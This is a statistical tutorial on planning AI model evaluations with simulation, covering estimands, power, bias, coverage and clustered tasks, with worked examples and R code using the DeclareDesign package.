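# Planning AI evaluations by simulation: statistical power, bias and coverage

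## What is an AI evaluation trying to estimate, and how can it go wrong?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. A *grader*, which may be a suite of automated tests, a person or another language model, marks the answers. The result is usually one number, such as the percentage of tasks solved. Developers and regulators use these numbers to rank models, track progress and help decide whether a model is safe to release.

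An evaluation's score comes from a limited number of tasks and attempts, so a second evaluation of the same model would usually give a somewhat different score. Evaluators have to choose how many tasks to write, how often to run the model on each, and how to analyse the results, mostly before they have any data. They can check such a plan by writing a program that generates simulated tasks, answers and grades for a model whose true score they have chosen. They then apply the planned analysis to thousands of these simulated datasets and count how often it gets the true score right. To do this, they first have to define what the true score measures.

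Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, once each, and solves 70. The *standard error* of this score is roughly the typical distance between a score and the value it estimates. For tasks marked 0 or 1, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula, √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed score and n is the number of tasks. Here the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 79%.

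### Two targets for one score

The *estimand* is the quantity the evaluators want to know, and the 70% could be an estimate of at least two such quantities. The *fixed-benchmark target* is the model's expected score on exactly these 100 tasks. The score is "expected" because language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The *task-population target* is the model's expected score on the wider class of tasks from which the 100 were sampled.

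The two quantities carry different uncertainty. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the model always solves 60, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. Its expected score is 70%. If the evaluators repeat the same 100 tasks, only the 20 uncertain ones can change the result, and the standard error is √(20 × 0.25) = 2.2 tasks, or 2.2 percentage points. If they draw 100 new tasks from the same mixture, the number of tasks of each kind also varies, and the standard error is 4.6 points again. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its score on the fixed benchmark has no sampling noise, but the textbook formula still produces an error bar.

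Real models are fairly close to that extreme. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. If an analyst pools one model's 495 runs and treats them as independent, the interval around its pass rate is about half as wide as it should be for new problems, because repeated runs on one problem add less information than runs on different problems. For the fixed set of 99, the same interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because the formula counts lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise.

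The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Its web page *New Report*, which announces the technical report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), notes that two models can differ significantly in the first and not in the second. Some benchmarks now report an interval for each target. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on 100 engineering tasks, reports one interval for how much a score would change on a different but equally reasonable set of tasks, and another for noise between runs on the same set.

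Evaluators can estimate a model's performance on a fixed benchmark or on a wider population of tasks. Miller treats the questions as draws from an unseen "super-population", arguing that an evaluation is trying to measure an underlying skill rather than performance on particular questions. Ye holds that the fixed benchmark is the right target for reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and that the population is right when the problems stand in for a class of tasks. For most decisions about safety or deployment, the population seems the better choice, since hardly anybody cares about those 100 tasks as such. However, benchmark authors seldom draw tasks at random from any population. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the most recent problems available, and they call it an idealisation to treat their own data as a sample from a population.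 An interval for the task population accounts for random variation in which tasks are drawn, but not for bias in how they were chosen.

A wider claim is also subject to more sources of chance. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of 37 questions that compares models with people, places OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. The 95% lower confidence bound on that estimate is the 86th percentile, after allowing for variation between runs, the small set of questions and the five people who supplied the human scores.

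### Stating the target first

*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) proposes that evaluators define the estimand, the quantity they want to estimate, before they choose any method. The idea is adapted from international guidelines for clinical trials. In the paper's *estimands framework*, the definition has four parts: the population of interest, the way of obtaining data and handling problems such as inconsistent labels, the metric for each item, and the rule that combines the items into one number. Evaluators then choose how to estimate that number and express its uncertainty.

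One of their examples shows why the population of questions must be specified before asking which model is better. On a benchmark of instructions about formatting, the open model Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80% and 45%. If the population contains only these two kinds of question, Llama has the higher overall success rate when more than about 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral does when fewer are.

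Once the estimand is fixed, the evaluators need an *estimator*, the rule that turns the data into an estimate. In the running example, the rule is to divide the number of tasks solved by the number attempted. An estimator can go wrong through bias or variance. *Bias* is the average difference between the estimate and the estimand over repetitions of the evaluation. For example, a grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one turns a true 70% into 73% on average. *Variance* measures how much the estimates scatter from one repetition to the next. The standard error is its square root, so a standard error of 4.6 points is a variance of 21 squared points. Adding tasks reduces the variance but not the grader's bias.

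Bias does the most harm when it differs between the models being compared. Binette and Reiter compared two programs that sort 400 photographs of 40 people by identity. They used the F-score, which combines the share of claimed matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. On the full collection, the programs scored 0.87 and 0.73. Evaluators often label only a small part of such a collection, so Binette and Reiter repeatedly drew ten people at random and scored the programs on their photographs. The better program still averaged 0.87, but the worse one averaged 0.90 and scored higher in 66% of the draws. This happened because the small samples have one true match for every ten non-matching pairs, against roughly one for every 43 in the full collection, so false matches have fewer chances to occur.

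The interval around an estimate can also be too narrow or too wide. Its *coverage* is the share of repetitions in which it contains the estimand, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Actual coverage depends on the target. For the model with 20 uncertain tasks, an interval built from the run-to-run error of 2.2 points covers the fixed-benchmark target about 95% of the time, but the task-population target only about 66% of the time (by the normal approximation, as with the other worked figures below). An interval built from the 4.6-point error is too wide for the fixed-benchmark target and covers it nearly always.

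A definition of "over repetitions" must therefore specify what is repeated. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a narrower definition than either of the two above. In its example, evaluators plan five runs on each of 880 coding tasks but can afford only some of those runs. The estimand is the score over all 4,400 planned runs, and coverage refers to repeated random choices of which runs to observe, with every outcome already fixed.

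### False alarms, missed differences and exaggerated ones

Most evaluations compare models. Suppose a second model attempts 100 fresh tasks of the same kind. If both models score near 70%, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 4.6, or about 6.5 points. Under the usual test, a difference is *statistically significant* when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here 12.7 points.

The *false positive rate* is the share of repetitions in which a test reports a difference when none exists. This test has a rate of 5%, so two equally good models would look different in one evaluation out of twenty. *Power* is the share of repetitions in which the test detects a real difference of a stated size. If the second model is truly 5 points better, the power is about 12%. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that the design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. It equals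 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to cross the threshold, plus 0.84 so that 80% of the estimates cross it). With a hundred tasks per model, that is about 18 points, so this design cannot reliably distinguish a 70% model from an 80% one.

Giving both models the same tasks makes the estimated difference between them more precise, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and this shared difficulty cancels out when their scores are subtracted. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular evaluations. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 4.6 points and the minimum detectable effect to about 13 points, which is still large. The paper calculates that detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes about 969 independent questions, assuming a correlation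 of 0.5 and no randomness in how the models answer.

A test with low statistical power can mislead even when it finds a significant effect. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014), written mainly with psychology in mind, describes two errors that a significant result can contain: it can have the wrong sign (a *type S* error), or it can overstate the size of the effect (a *type M* error, for magnitude). The paper measures type M errors by the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect size.

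Both follow from the significance threshold. When the true difference is 5 points and only differences above 12.7 points count as significant, every significant result is at least 2.5 times the size of the true difference. The average is about 3.2 times, so evaluators who detect this improvement will typically report about 16 points. About 3% of the significant results also favour the worse model. When the true difference is 1 point, the test is close to useless because a third of its significant results have the wrong sign. At 80% power, Gelman and Carlin put the exaggeration ratio at 1.12 and the risk of a wrong sign at about one in a million. Exaggeration becomes a problem below roughly 50% power, and wrong signs below roughly 10%.

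A large sample can still produce misleading significant results if the true effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin re-examined a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than the rest, a statistically significant difference. Other research suggested that any real difference would be well below 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from that survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference about eightfold.

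### Tasks that share a source

So far we have treated every task as separate evidence. Often several tasks share a *source*, such as a passage of text with six questions about it, a template with different numbers filled in, or a code repository with several bugs to fix. A model that handles one repository well will probably solve most of its tasks, so the fifth result from that repository adds less evidence than the first.

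The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures the overlap. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between sources and not within them. At ρ = 0 the source makes no difference; at ρ = 1 all the tasks from one source succeed or fail together. Call the variance of a single outcome σ² and suppose that each source supplies m tasks. The sum of the m outcomes has variance mσ² from the tasks themselves, plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different tasks. Independent tasks would give mσ² alone. The ratio between the two is the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average:

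design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If the 100 tasks come from 20 repositories with five tasks each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error rises from 4.6 points to 6.8, and the 100 tasks give as much information about the task population as 45 independent ones. The same formula applies to repeated runs of one task, with runs in place of tasks, which is why pooling five runs per problem gave Zhou and colleagues such narrow intervals for new problems. Shared repositories do not raise the standard error in this way for the fixed-benchmark target, because a repetition would use the same repositories.

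The correction for questions that share a passage can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error by only about 10%.

### Where the formulas run out

Each formula above handles one complication under simplified conditions. The design effect, for example, assumes that every source supplies the same number of tasks. Some extensions handle more, such as Miller's sample-size formula, which allows for both related questions and repeated runs. But a real evaluation may have two tasks from one repository and thirty from another, three runs per task, a language model as grader that makes more mistakes on long answers, and a dozen models to compare, and no textbook has a formula for that whole combination. Making many comparisons also raises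 the chance of a false positive. Ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive 40% of the time when there are no real differences.

Simulation gets around this problem by counting right and wrong results. The 66% in the photograph example came from 20,000 random draws of ten people, and Binette and Reiter could mark each draw right or wrong because they had the correct identities for all 400 pictures. Evaluators planning a new test don't have the correct answers, so they have to specify an imagined world in which they do.

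## How is an evaluation written down so that it can be simulated?

Political scientists face a similar problem when they plan surveys and field experiments. *Declaring and Diagnosing Research Designs* (Blair, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) describes how to write a whole study as a computer program before collecting data. The program has four elements: a *model* of how the world works, an *inquiry* about that world, a *data strategy* for collecting observations and an *answer strategy* for analysing them. *Declaring* a design means writing these elements in code.

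In this framework, "model" means a set of assumptions about the world, not an AI model. For an AI evaluation, *simulated world* is a less confusing name.

### What each element contains

A simulated world needs a list of variables, rules for how some of them depend on others, and a probability distribution for the variables that don't depend on any others. In the earlier example, an AI model always solves some tasks, never solves others and solves the rest half the time. The variables are the kind of task and the model's result on it. The rule sets the chance of success at 1, 0 or 0.5, depending on the kind of task. The three kinds make up 60%, 20% and 20% of the tasks, and these shares are the distribution.

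The inquiry is a question with a definite answer, called the estimand, in the simulated world. If the question is what the AI model's expected score is over all tasks, the estimand is 70%.

The data strategy covers *sampling* (which tasks the evaluators use), *assignment* (which model attempts which task, and under what conditions) and *measurement* (how an attempt becomes a recorded score).

The answer strategy is the planned analysis, including the estimator and anything else the evaluators will report, such as an interval or a significance test. It must produce an answer for every possible dataset, including one in which a model solves nothing. A plan to read the transcripts and form a judgement doesn't meet this requirement. Blair and colleagues accept that some research is hard to declare because researchers may have good grounds for their conclusion but be unable to say what they would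 have concluded from different data.

Each run of the program gives an estimate and an estimand, and the evaluators record the gap between them. They can then change one element, keep the other three, and run it again. In an example from Blair and colleagues, a researcher wants to estimate the effect of X on Y, but a third variable, Z, raises both. With the paper's numbers, a regression of Y on X alone overstates the effect by 0.5 on average, and collecting more data doesn't reduce the bias. The researcher can remove it by changing the data strategy to assign X at random, or the answer strategy to adjust for Z. AI leaderboards can have the same problem if developers give their best models the largest reasoning budgets. A regression of score on budget then overstates the budget's effect, because some of the difference in scores comes from the better models.

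### What happens when an element is missing

A plan written in prose can leave out an element without anybody noticing. For example, "We will compare A and B on 200 coding tasks and test whether the difference is significant" doesn't say where the tasks come from or how to combine several runs into one score. A program written from this plan would stop with an error, because the analysis needs a column of scores that no earlier step has created.

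Which elements evaluators need to declare depends on what they want to know about the design. A *diagnosand* is a summary of how a design performs over many simulated datasets, such as its bias or power. Blair and colleagues call a design "diagnosand-complete" for a diagnosand if that diagnosand can be calculated from the declaration. Calculating bias requires an estimand but no significance test, while power can be calculated without an estimand as long as the declaration includes a test and a threshold.

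Code that runs can still describe an incomplete plan, because running it reveals only the gaps that block a calculation. A design without an inquiry can give a plausible power figure even though nobody has decided what the evaluation is measuring. Evaluators who calculate only power will miss that gap, which is the most important one.

Most ordinary power calculators accept a sample size and an effect size, but offer almost no way to describe the simulated world, the question or the analysis. Blair and colleagues tried the available tools on an experiment in which the chance of receiving the treatment differed between groups of subjects. None of the tools could account for the resulting bias in a simple comparison of averages, and none calculated bias or coverage.

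The way tasks are assigned to models can bias a comparison. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and that two equally good models each solve 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. The evaluators give model A 80 easy and 20 hard tasks, and give model B the rest. On average, A solves 80 of its 100 tasks and B solves 50, so the models appear to differ by 30 percentage points. A declared design includes the cause of this gap, because its assignment step has to specify which tasks go to which model. A power calculator's input of "100 tasks per model" leaves that out.

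The same exercise also showed why power alone is a poor guide. One of the three analyses that Blair and colleagues compared had the highest power only because its standard errors were too small, so its confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should have.

### The same elements in an AI evaluation

**Population.** The simulated world of an AI evaluation has several layers. Sources contain tasks, models make one or more runs at each task, and graders mark the runs. For each layer, the evaluators have to decide what would change if somebody repeated the evaluation. The models usually stay the same, because the question is about those particular models. Whether the tasks and sources change depends on the choice of target. Graders may stay the same or change. A single LLM judge that marks everything would have the same faults in every repetition, whereas a team of five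 hired experts would probably have different members next time.

A task's **potential outcomes** are the results it would give under every condition, including conditions that nobody tries. With two models, A and B, each task has two potential outcomes, and with two models and three prompts it has six. If the models' answers are partly random, each potential outcome is a probability of success, and each run succeeds with that probability. A real evaluation reveals results only for the combinations that the evaluators run. The simulation contains every potential outcome, so the true difference between A and B is defined even if the two models are never run on the same task.

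**Sampling.** The sampling step should copy how the evaluators will choose tasks, which is often not at random. They may choose code repositories first and then take every task in them, or use the newest problems. Some benchmark authors keep only tasks that an existing model fails. All of these methods are easy to code, and the last can badly distort a comparison, as the example below shows.

**Assignment.** A *crossed* design gives every task to every model. The comparison is *paired* if the analysis then subtracts one model's score from another's on each task. If the budget is too small for a crossed design, evaluators can divide the tasks among the models at random. In a *blocked* assignment, they first sort tasks into groups, such as easy and hard, and randomise separately within each group. In a *clustered* assignment, a whole group receives the same condition, for example when all the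 tasks from one repository use the same prompt. The same terms apply to assigning prompts and graders, and to experiments that give some people access to an AI system and refuse it to others.

The best assignment can depend on the simulated world. Blair and colleagues compare two designs for studying two treatments. In an AI evaluation, the treatments might be a new prompt and access to a search tool, and the question might be how much the prompt helps a model without the tool. One design tries all four combinations, and the other leaves out the combination of both treatments. The planned analysis assumes that the two effects add up. If they do, the four-way design is more precise, because it compares half of the data with the other half instead of a third with a third. If they don't, the four-way design is biased, by half the interaction when the groups are equal in size. For example, if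 the prompt adds 20 points more with the tool than without it, the analysis overstates the prompt's effect without the tool by 10 points.

**Measurement.** In the framework, measurement turns a value that nobody can observe directly into a recorded one, possibly with errors. Blair and colleagues give the example of people who overstate how likely they are to vote. In an AI evaluation, the hidden value is whether the answer is right, and the recorded value is the grader's mark. The program should keep the two in separate columns, even when the evaluators expect the grader to be perfect, so that they can add grading errors and see the effect.

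**Estimator.** The estimator should be the code that the evaluators will later apply to the real results, including its treatment of missing answers and repeated runs. A simulation with a simplified estimator measures the performance of an analysis that the evaluators will not use. Blair and colleagues found this mismatch in how researchers used power calculators.

### Two models on the same 200 tasks

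Suppose that evaluators want to know how much better model B is than model A, and plan to give both models the same 200 tasks, once each. They assume the following results over the whole population of tasks:

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 54% | 6% | 60% |
| **A fails** | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| **Total** | 66% | 34% | 100% |

B's true score is 66% and A's is 60%, so the true difference is 6 points. The 54% of tasks that both models solve and the 28% that neither solves don't affect this difference, which is 12% − 6%. An average sample of 200 tasks has 24 that only B solves and 12 that only A solves, so only 36 tasks distinguish the models. The correlation between the two models' scores is 0.62, near the top of the range that Anthropic reported for leading models.

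The program below declares this design in R, a programming language for statistics, using the DeclareDesign package. The `<-` sign gives a name to whatever follows it, the `+` sign joins one step to the next, and R ignores any text after a `#`.

```r
library(DeclareDesign)
library(randomizr)    # tools for random sampling and assignment

types   <- c("both", "only_A", "only_B", "neither")
n_tasks <- 200

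paired_design <-

  # SIMULATED WORLD: 100,000 possible tasks, with the result
  # that each model would get on each one (1 = solves, 0 = fails)
  declare_model(
    N        = 100000,
    type     = rep(types, times = c(54000, 6000, 12000, 28000)),
    A_solves = as.numeric(type %in% c("both", "only_A")),
    B_solves = as.numeric(type %in% c("both", "only_B"))
  ) +

  # INQUIRY: B's score minus A's over all 100,000 tasks
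  declare_inquiry(gap = mean(B_solves - A_solves)) +

  # DATA STRATEGY, sampling: draw 200 tasks at random
  declare_sampling(S = complete_rs(N, n = n_tasks)) +

  # DATA STRATEGY, measurement: a grader that makes no mistakes
  declare_measurement(
    A_score    = A_solves,
    B_score    = B_solves,
    difference = B_score - A_score
  ) +

  # ANSWER STRATEGY: average the 200 differences, with a
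  # standard error, a confidence interval and a p-value
  declare_estimator(
    difference ~ 1, .method = lm, term = "(Intercept)",
    inquiry = "gap"
  )
```

The population is large so that removing 200 tasks hardly changes it. The code has no assignment step because both models attempt every task. The last step is a regression with no explanatory variables, which gives the same result as a paired *t*-test.

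The estimand depends on whether the inquiry comes before or after the sampling step. Here it comes before, so `gap` is the difference over the task population, 0.06. If the evaluators moved the same line below the sampling step, R would calculate `gap` from the 200 chosen tasks, treating them as a fixed benchmark. The estimate would then always equal the estimand, because in this simulation each model always gets the same result on a given task and the grader is perfect. To add randomness between runs, the evaluators would replace the 1s and 0s with probabilities and draw each score in the measurement step.

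Small changes to the code describe quite different evaluations. If each task goes to only one model, the evaluators keep the first three steps and replace the rest:

```r
unpaired_design <-
  paired_design[1:3] +

  # Half of the tasks go to model B (Z = 1), half to model A (Z = 0)
  declare_assignment(Z = complete_ra(N)) +

  # Record only the result of the model that attempts the task
  declare_measurement(score = ifelse(Z == 1, B_solves, A_solves)) +

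  # Compare the two groups' average scores
  declare_estimator(score ~ Z, .method = lm, term = "Z",
                    inquiry = "gap")
```

One line, `declare_sampling(filter = A_solves == 0)`, keeps only the tasks A fails. A then scores 0 and B, which solves 12 of every 40 remaining tasks, scores 30%, so the estimated difference is 30 points when the true difference is 6. The inquiry still gives 0.06 because it comes before the filter. If it came after, the program would correctly report no bias, but only because the inquiry would then be the difference on the tasks A fails.

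Simulating an imperfect grader requires changing the measurement step. For example, `A_score = ifelse(A_solves == 1, 1, rbinom(N, 1, 0.10))` describes a grader that accepts all of A's right answers and 10% of A's wrong ones.

### Adding 20 sources of ten tasks

Now suppose that the 200 tasks come from 20 code repositories, with ten tasks each. The simulation needs to make tasks from the same repository tend to have similar results. One simple rule is to give each repository a typical kind of task, such as "only B solves it". Each task then either takes its repository's typical kind or gets a kind of its own.

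```r
shares <- c(0.54, 0.06, 0.12, 0.28)
rho    <- 0.2     # intraclass correlation: a placeholder value

clustered_design <-

  # SIMULATED WORLD: 10,000 sources with ten tasks each
  declare_model(
    N           = 100000,
    source_id   = rep(1:10000, each = 10),
    source_type = rep(sample(types, 10000, replace = TRUE,
                             prob = shares), each = 10),
    own_type    = sample(types, N, replace = TRUE, prob = shares),
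    follows     = rbinom(N, 1, sqrt(rho)),
    type        = ifelse(follows == 1, source_type, own_type),
    A_solves    = as.numeric(type %in% c("both", "only_A")),
    B_solves    = as.numeric(type %in% c("both", "only_B"))
  ) +

  paired_design[2] +      # the same inquiry

  # Draw 20 whole sources, which gives 200 tasks
  declare_sampling(S = cluster_rs(clusters = source_id, n = 20)) +

  paired_design[4:5] +    # the same grading and the same analysis

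  # A second analysis, which allows for the shared sources
  declare_estimator(
    difference ~ 1, .method = estimatr::lm_robust,
    clusters = source_id, term = "(Intercept)",
    inquiry = "gap", label = "allows_for_sources"
  )
```

A task follows its source with probability √ρ, so two tasks from one source both follow it with probability √ρ × √ρ = ρ. If both follow, they are of the same kind, and otherwise they are independent, so the correlation between them is exactly ρ. The overall shares still average 54%, 6%, 12% and 28%, but R now draws the population at random, so the true difference varies by about 0.2 around 6 points. R recalculates the estimand on every run and compares each estimate with the correct value for its own population.

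This rule is convenient but probably not very realistic, because it gives the same intraclass correlation to A's scores, B's scores and the difference between them. A real repository may be hard for both models, which would make each model's scores strongly correlated within a source, but not the differences between them. A paired comparison depends on the correlation between the differences, so evaluators who took ρ from one model's scores could overestimate how much the shared sources reduce statistical power.

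The program now contains two analyses. The original treats the 200 tasks as independent, and the new one estimates its standard error from the variation between sources. Evaluators can compare the two on the same simulated datasets before choosing one.

### Software for declaring designs

DeclareDesign treats each step as a function, a piece of code that takes an input and returns an output. After the first step, most functions take the current table of data, change it and pass it on. Evaluators can write their own functions if the package has nothing suitable, for example to simulate a grader with an unusual pattern of errors. The framework can also be used without this software. Blair and colleagues say that the principles hold for any implementation, and DeclareDesign's *design declaration in other languages* (2025) includes versions of a simple experiment in Python, Stata and Excel.

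The package changed a great deal in 2026, so old examples may not run. Version 1.1.1 appeared on CRAN, the main public archive of R packages, on 28 April 2026 (*DeclareDesign*, Blair, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), and a mirror of the archive still listed it in August. By early November the R Project (2026) was running its routine checks on version 2.0.0, so 2.0 is the current release. The new version's manual, *A Tidyverse-First Research Design Declaration and Diagnosis Tool* (Coppock, Blair and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a complete rewrite.

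Most `declare_` functions work as before. The main differences concern the simulated world. Older tutorials build it with `declare_population()` and `declare_potential_outcomes()`, then use `declare_reveal()` after assignment to select the outcome that the researchers observe. In 2021, the developers added `declare_model()`, which replaces the first two functions. In version 2.0, `declare_population()` still runs but produces a warning, while `declare_potential_outcomes()` and `declare_reveal()` produce errors. `declare_measurement()` replaces `declare_reveal()`.

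DeclareDesign 2.0 closes one gap of the kind described above. Users have to specify which inquiry each estimator is meant to answer. According to the release notes, if they supplied the inquiry in the wrong form in version 1, the design still ran but its estimands were missing. Version 2.0 stops with an error. Other gaps remain easy to overlook. If a sampling step doesn't specify which rows to keep, the package keeps all of them and only issues a warning, so a planned sample of 200 tasks could become the whole population of 100,000.

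The new version's `redesign()` function suits AI evaluations particularly well. It can change any value named outside the steps. For example, `redesign(paired_design, n_tasks = c(200, 400, 800))` produces three designs to compare. The function can't change the 100,000 in the example, because that number appears only inside a step.

Users can also repeat one step many times while everything before it stays fixed. Evaluators can imitate repeated runs on one fixed benchmark by repeating only a measurement step that draws random answers. They can add the variation that comes from new tasks by repeating the sampling step too. Coppock and colleagues provide a breakdown of the variance by repeated step, which here separates the noise between runs from the noise between samples of tasks.

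*How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduces sk-power, a free Python library made specifically for language evaluations. It is modelled on scikit-learn, which many machine-learning researchers already use, and lets users simulate evaluation scenarios, estimate the minimum detectable effect and check how far to trust a reported gain. Basile and colleagues argue that many language evaluations have too little power, and that this leads researchers to overstate improvements.

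For a standard comparison of two models on one test set, sk-power is probably the quicker choice, especially for a team that works in Python. DeclareDesign takes longer to learn, but its users can write out each part of the evaluation separately, which helps when tasks share sources, graders make mistakes or the benchmark's tasks were chosen in an unusual way.

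## How does simulation yield bias, coverage and power?

A single run of a declared design produces one estimate from one simulated dataset. That estimate may be close to the truth or far from it by chance, so evaluators can learn little about the design from it. They therefore run the simulation thousands of times and summarise all the results.

Every repetition follows the same steps:

1. Draw a simulated world: the tasks, and the result that each model would get on each of them.
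2. Calculate the estimand from that world and store it.
3. Draw the data, by choosing tasks, running the models and grading the answers as the plan describes.
4. Apply the planned analysis to those data alone.
5. Store the estimate, its confidence interval and its p-value next to the estimand.

The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. A result counts as significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

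In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) gave an early description of this loop for research on language processing. They advise evaluators to choose the statistical test first, because the test determines how much detail the simulated world needs. To compare two models on the same tasks, their program needs only the difference in accuracy and the share of tasks on which the models agree. In the running example, models A and B differ by 6 points and agree on 82% of tasks, so the other 18% must split into 12% that only B solves and 6% that only A solves.

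The R program below runs the loop for that example. It draws tasks directly from the assumed percentages instead of from a list of 100,000, so the estimand is exactly 6 points every time.

```r
shares <- c(both = 0.54, only_A = 0.06, only_B = 0.12, neither = 0.28)
truth  <- 0.12 - 0.06

one_repetition <- function(n_tasks = 200) {
  type       <- sample(names(shares), n_tasks, replace = TRUE, prob = shares)
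  difference <- (type == "only_B") - (type == "only_A")
  test       <- t.test(difference)
  c(estimate = mean(difference),
    low      = test$conf.int[1],
    high     = test$conf.int[2],
    p        = test$p.value)
}

runs <- as.data.frame(t(replicate(10000, one_repetition())))

mean(runs$estimate) - truth                     # bias
mean(runs$low <= truth & truth <= runs$high)    # coverage
mean(runs$p <= 0.05)                            # power
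```

The table `runs` has one row per simulated evaluation, and each of the last three lines reduces the table to one number. In DeclareDesign, `diagnose_design()` does the same for a declared design.

### Formulas for the diagnosands

Blair and colleagues call a value from one repetition, such as the difference between the estimate and the estimand, a *diagnostic statistic*. The formulas below summarise these values across repetitions. M is the number of repetitions, e is the estimate, θ is the estimand, and L and U are the lower and upper ends of the interval. Σ sums over the repetitions, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

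| Diagnosand | Formula |
|---|---|
| Bias | Σ(e − θ) / M |
| Root mean squared error | √(Σ(e − θ)² / M) |
| Coverage | Σ 1[L ≤ θ ≤ U] / M |
| Power | Σ 1[p ≤ 0.05] / M, in a world with a real difference |
| False positive rate | Σ 1[p ≤ 0.05] / M, in a world with no difference |
| Exaggeration ratio | average size of the significant estimates / size of θ |

The root mean squared error combines bias and variance. When the estimand is the same in every repetition, its square equals the squared bias plus the variance of the estimates. A slightly biased estimator can therefore have a lower root mean squared error than a less biased one if its estimates vary much less.

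Power and the false positive rate have the same formula but use different simulated worlds, so evaluators need to run the program at least twice, once with a real difference and once without. For the second run of the example, they could set `only_A` and `only_B` to 9% each and `truth` to zero. Card and colleagues count a significant result towards power only if it also has the right sign, which makes almost no difference unless power is very low.

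### How many repetitions are enough?

A diagnosand computed from 1,000 repetitions is an estimate, and a second batch of 1,000 would give a slightly different value. This variation is the *Monte Carlo error*. For a diagnosand that is a proportion, such as power or coverage, its standard error is √(d(1 − d)/M), where d is the diagnosand's value and M is the number of repetitions. With 1,000 repetitions, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points for a power of 80% and 0.7 points for a coverage of 95%. For bias, the standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by √M, or about 0.1 points in the two-model example.

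A thousand repetitions are enough to distinguish 50% power from 80%, but not 79% from 80%. Halving the simulation error takes four times as many repetitions, and estimating a power of 80% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 6,100. Rare outcomes need even more repetitions, since a batch of 1,000 may contain no significant results with the wrong sign if they occur once in 1,300 repetitions.

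Some diagnosands, such as the exaggeration ratio, have no simple formula for their Monte Carlo error. Blair and colleagues recommend the *bootstrap*. Each repetition draws as many rows as the stored results contain, at random and with replacement, and recalculates the diagnosand from them. The spread of the recalculated values estimates the Monte Carlo error.

More repetitions reduce only this error. If tasks from one repository are nearly independent in the simulation but strongly correlated in reality, the estimated power will be too high regardless of the number of repetitions.

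### Diagnosing the comparison of two models

The two-model example is simple enough to work out by hand with the normal approximation, and a simulation should give similar figures. B's score minus A's is +1 on 12% of tasks, −1 on 6% and 0 on the rest. The variance is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.1764, so the standard deviation, σ, is 0.42. With 200 independent tasks, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.42/√200, or 3.0 percentage points.

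The true difference of 6 points is therefore about 2.02 standard errors, and an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. Slightly more than half of the estimates meet that condition, so the power is about 52%. Even though the evaluation seems reasonably large, it would fail to detect a real 6-point improvement nearly half the time.

The number of tasks for 80% power comes from setting the true difference, δ, equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for N:

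N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

This gives 7.85 × 0.1764 / 0.0036, or about 385 tasks. Since δ is squared, detecting a 3-point difference would take roughly four times as many.

Much of even this modest power comes from pairing. If each model attempted its own 200 tasks, the standard error would be 4.8 points and the power about 24%. The unpaired design declared earlier divides one set of 200 tasks between the models, which leaves 100 each and a power of about 14%. Power is lowest of all, at about 12%, when both models attempt the same 200 tasks but the analysis treats the tasks as different. The estimates' standard deviation is still only 3.0 points, but the test uses a standard error of 4.8. A power calculator for two independent groups of 200 would still give 24% for this plan.

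If the 200 tasks come from 20 repositories with ten tasks each, and the differences have an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. This raises the standard error to 5.0 points and cuts the power to about 23%, or about 21% with the stricter threshold that a *t*-test uses for 20 groups. The significant estimates average about 12.6 points, 2.1 times the true difference. Reaching 80% power with ten tasks per repository would take about 1,077 tasks, or 108 repositories.

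An analysis that ignores the repositories still has about 52% power, but its false positive rate is about 24% instead of 5%, and its 95% interval contains the true difference only 76% of the time. The two analyses give the same estimate for every dataset and differ only in the standard error.

### Low power in earlier benchmark comparisons

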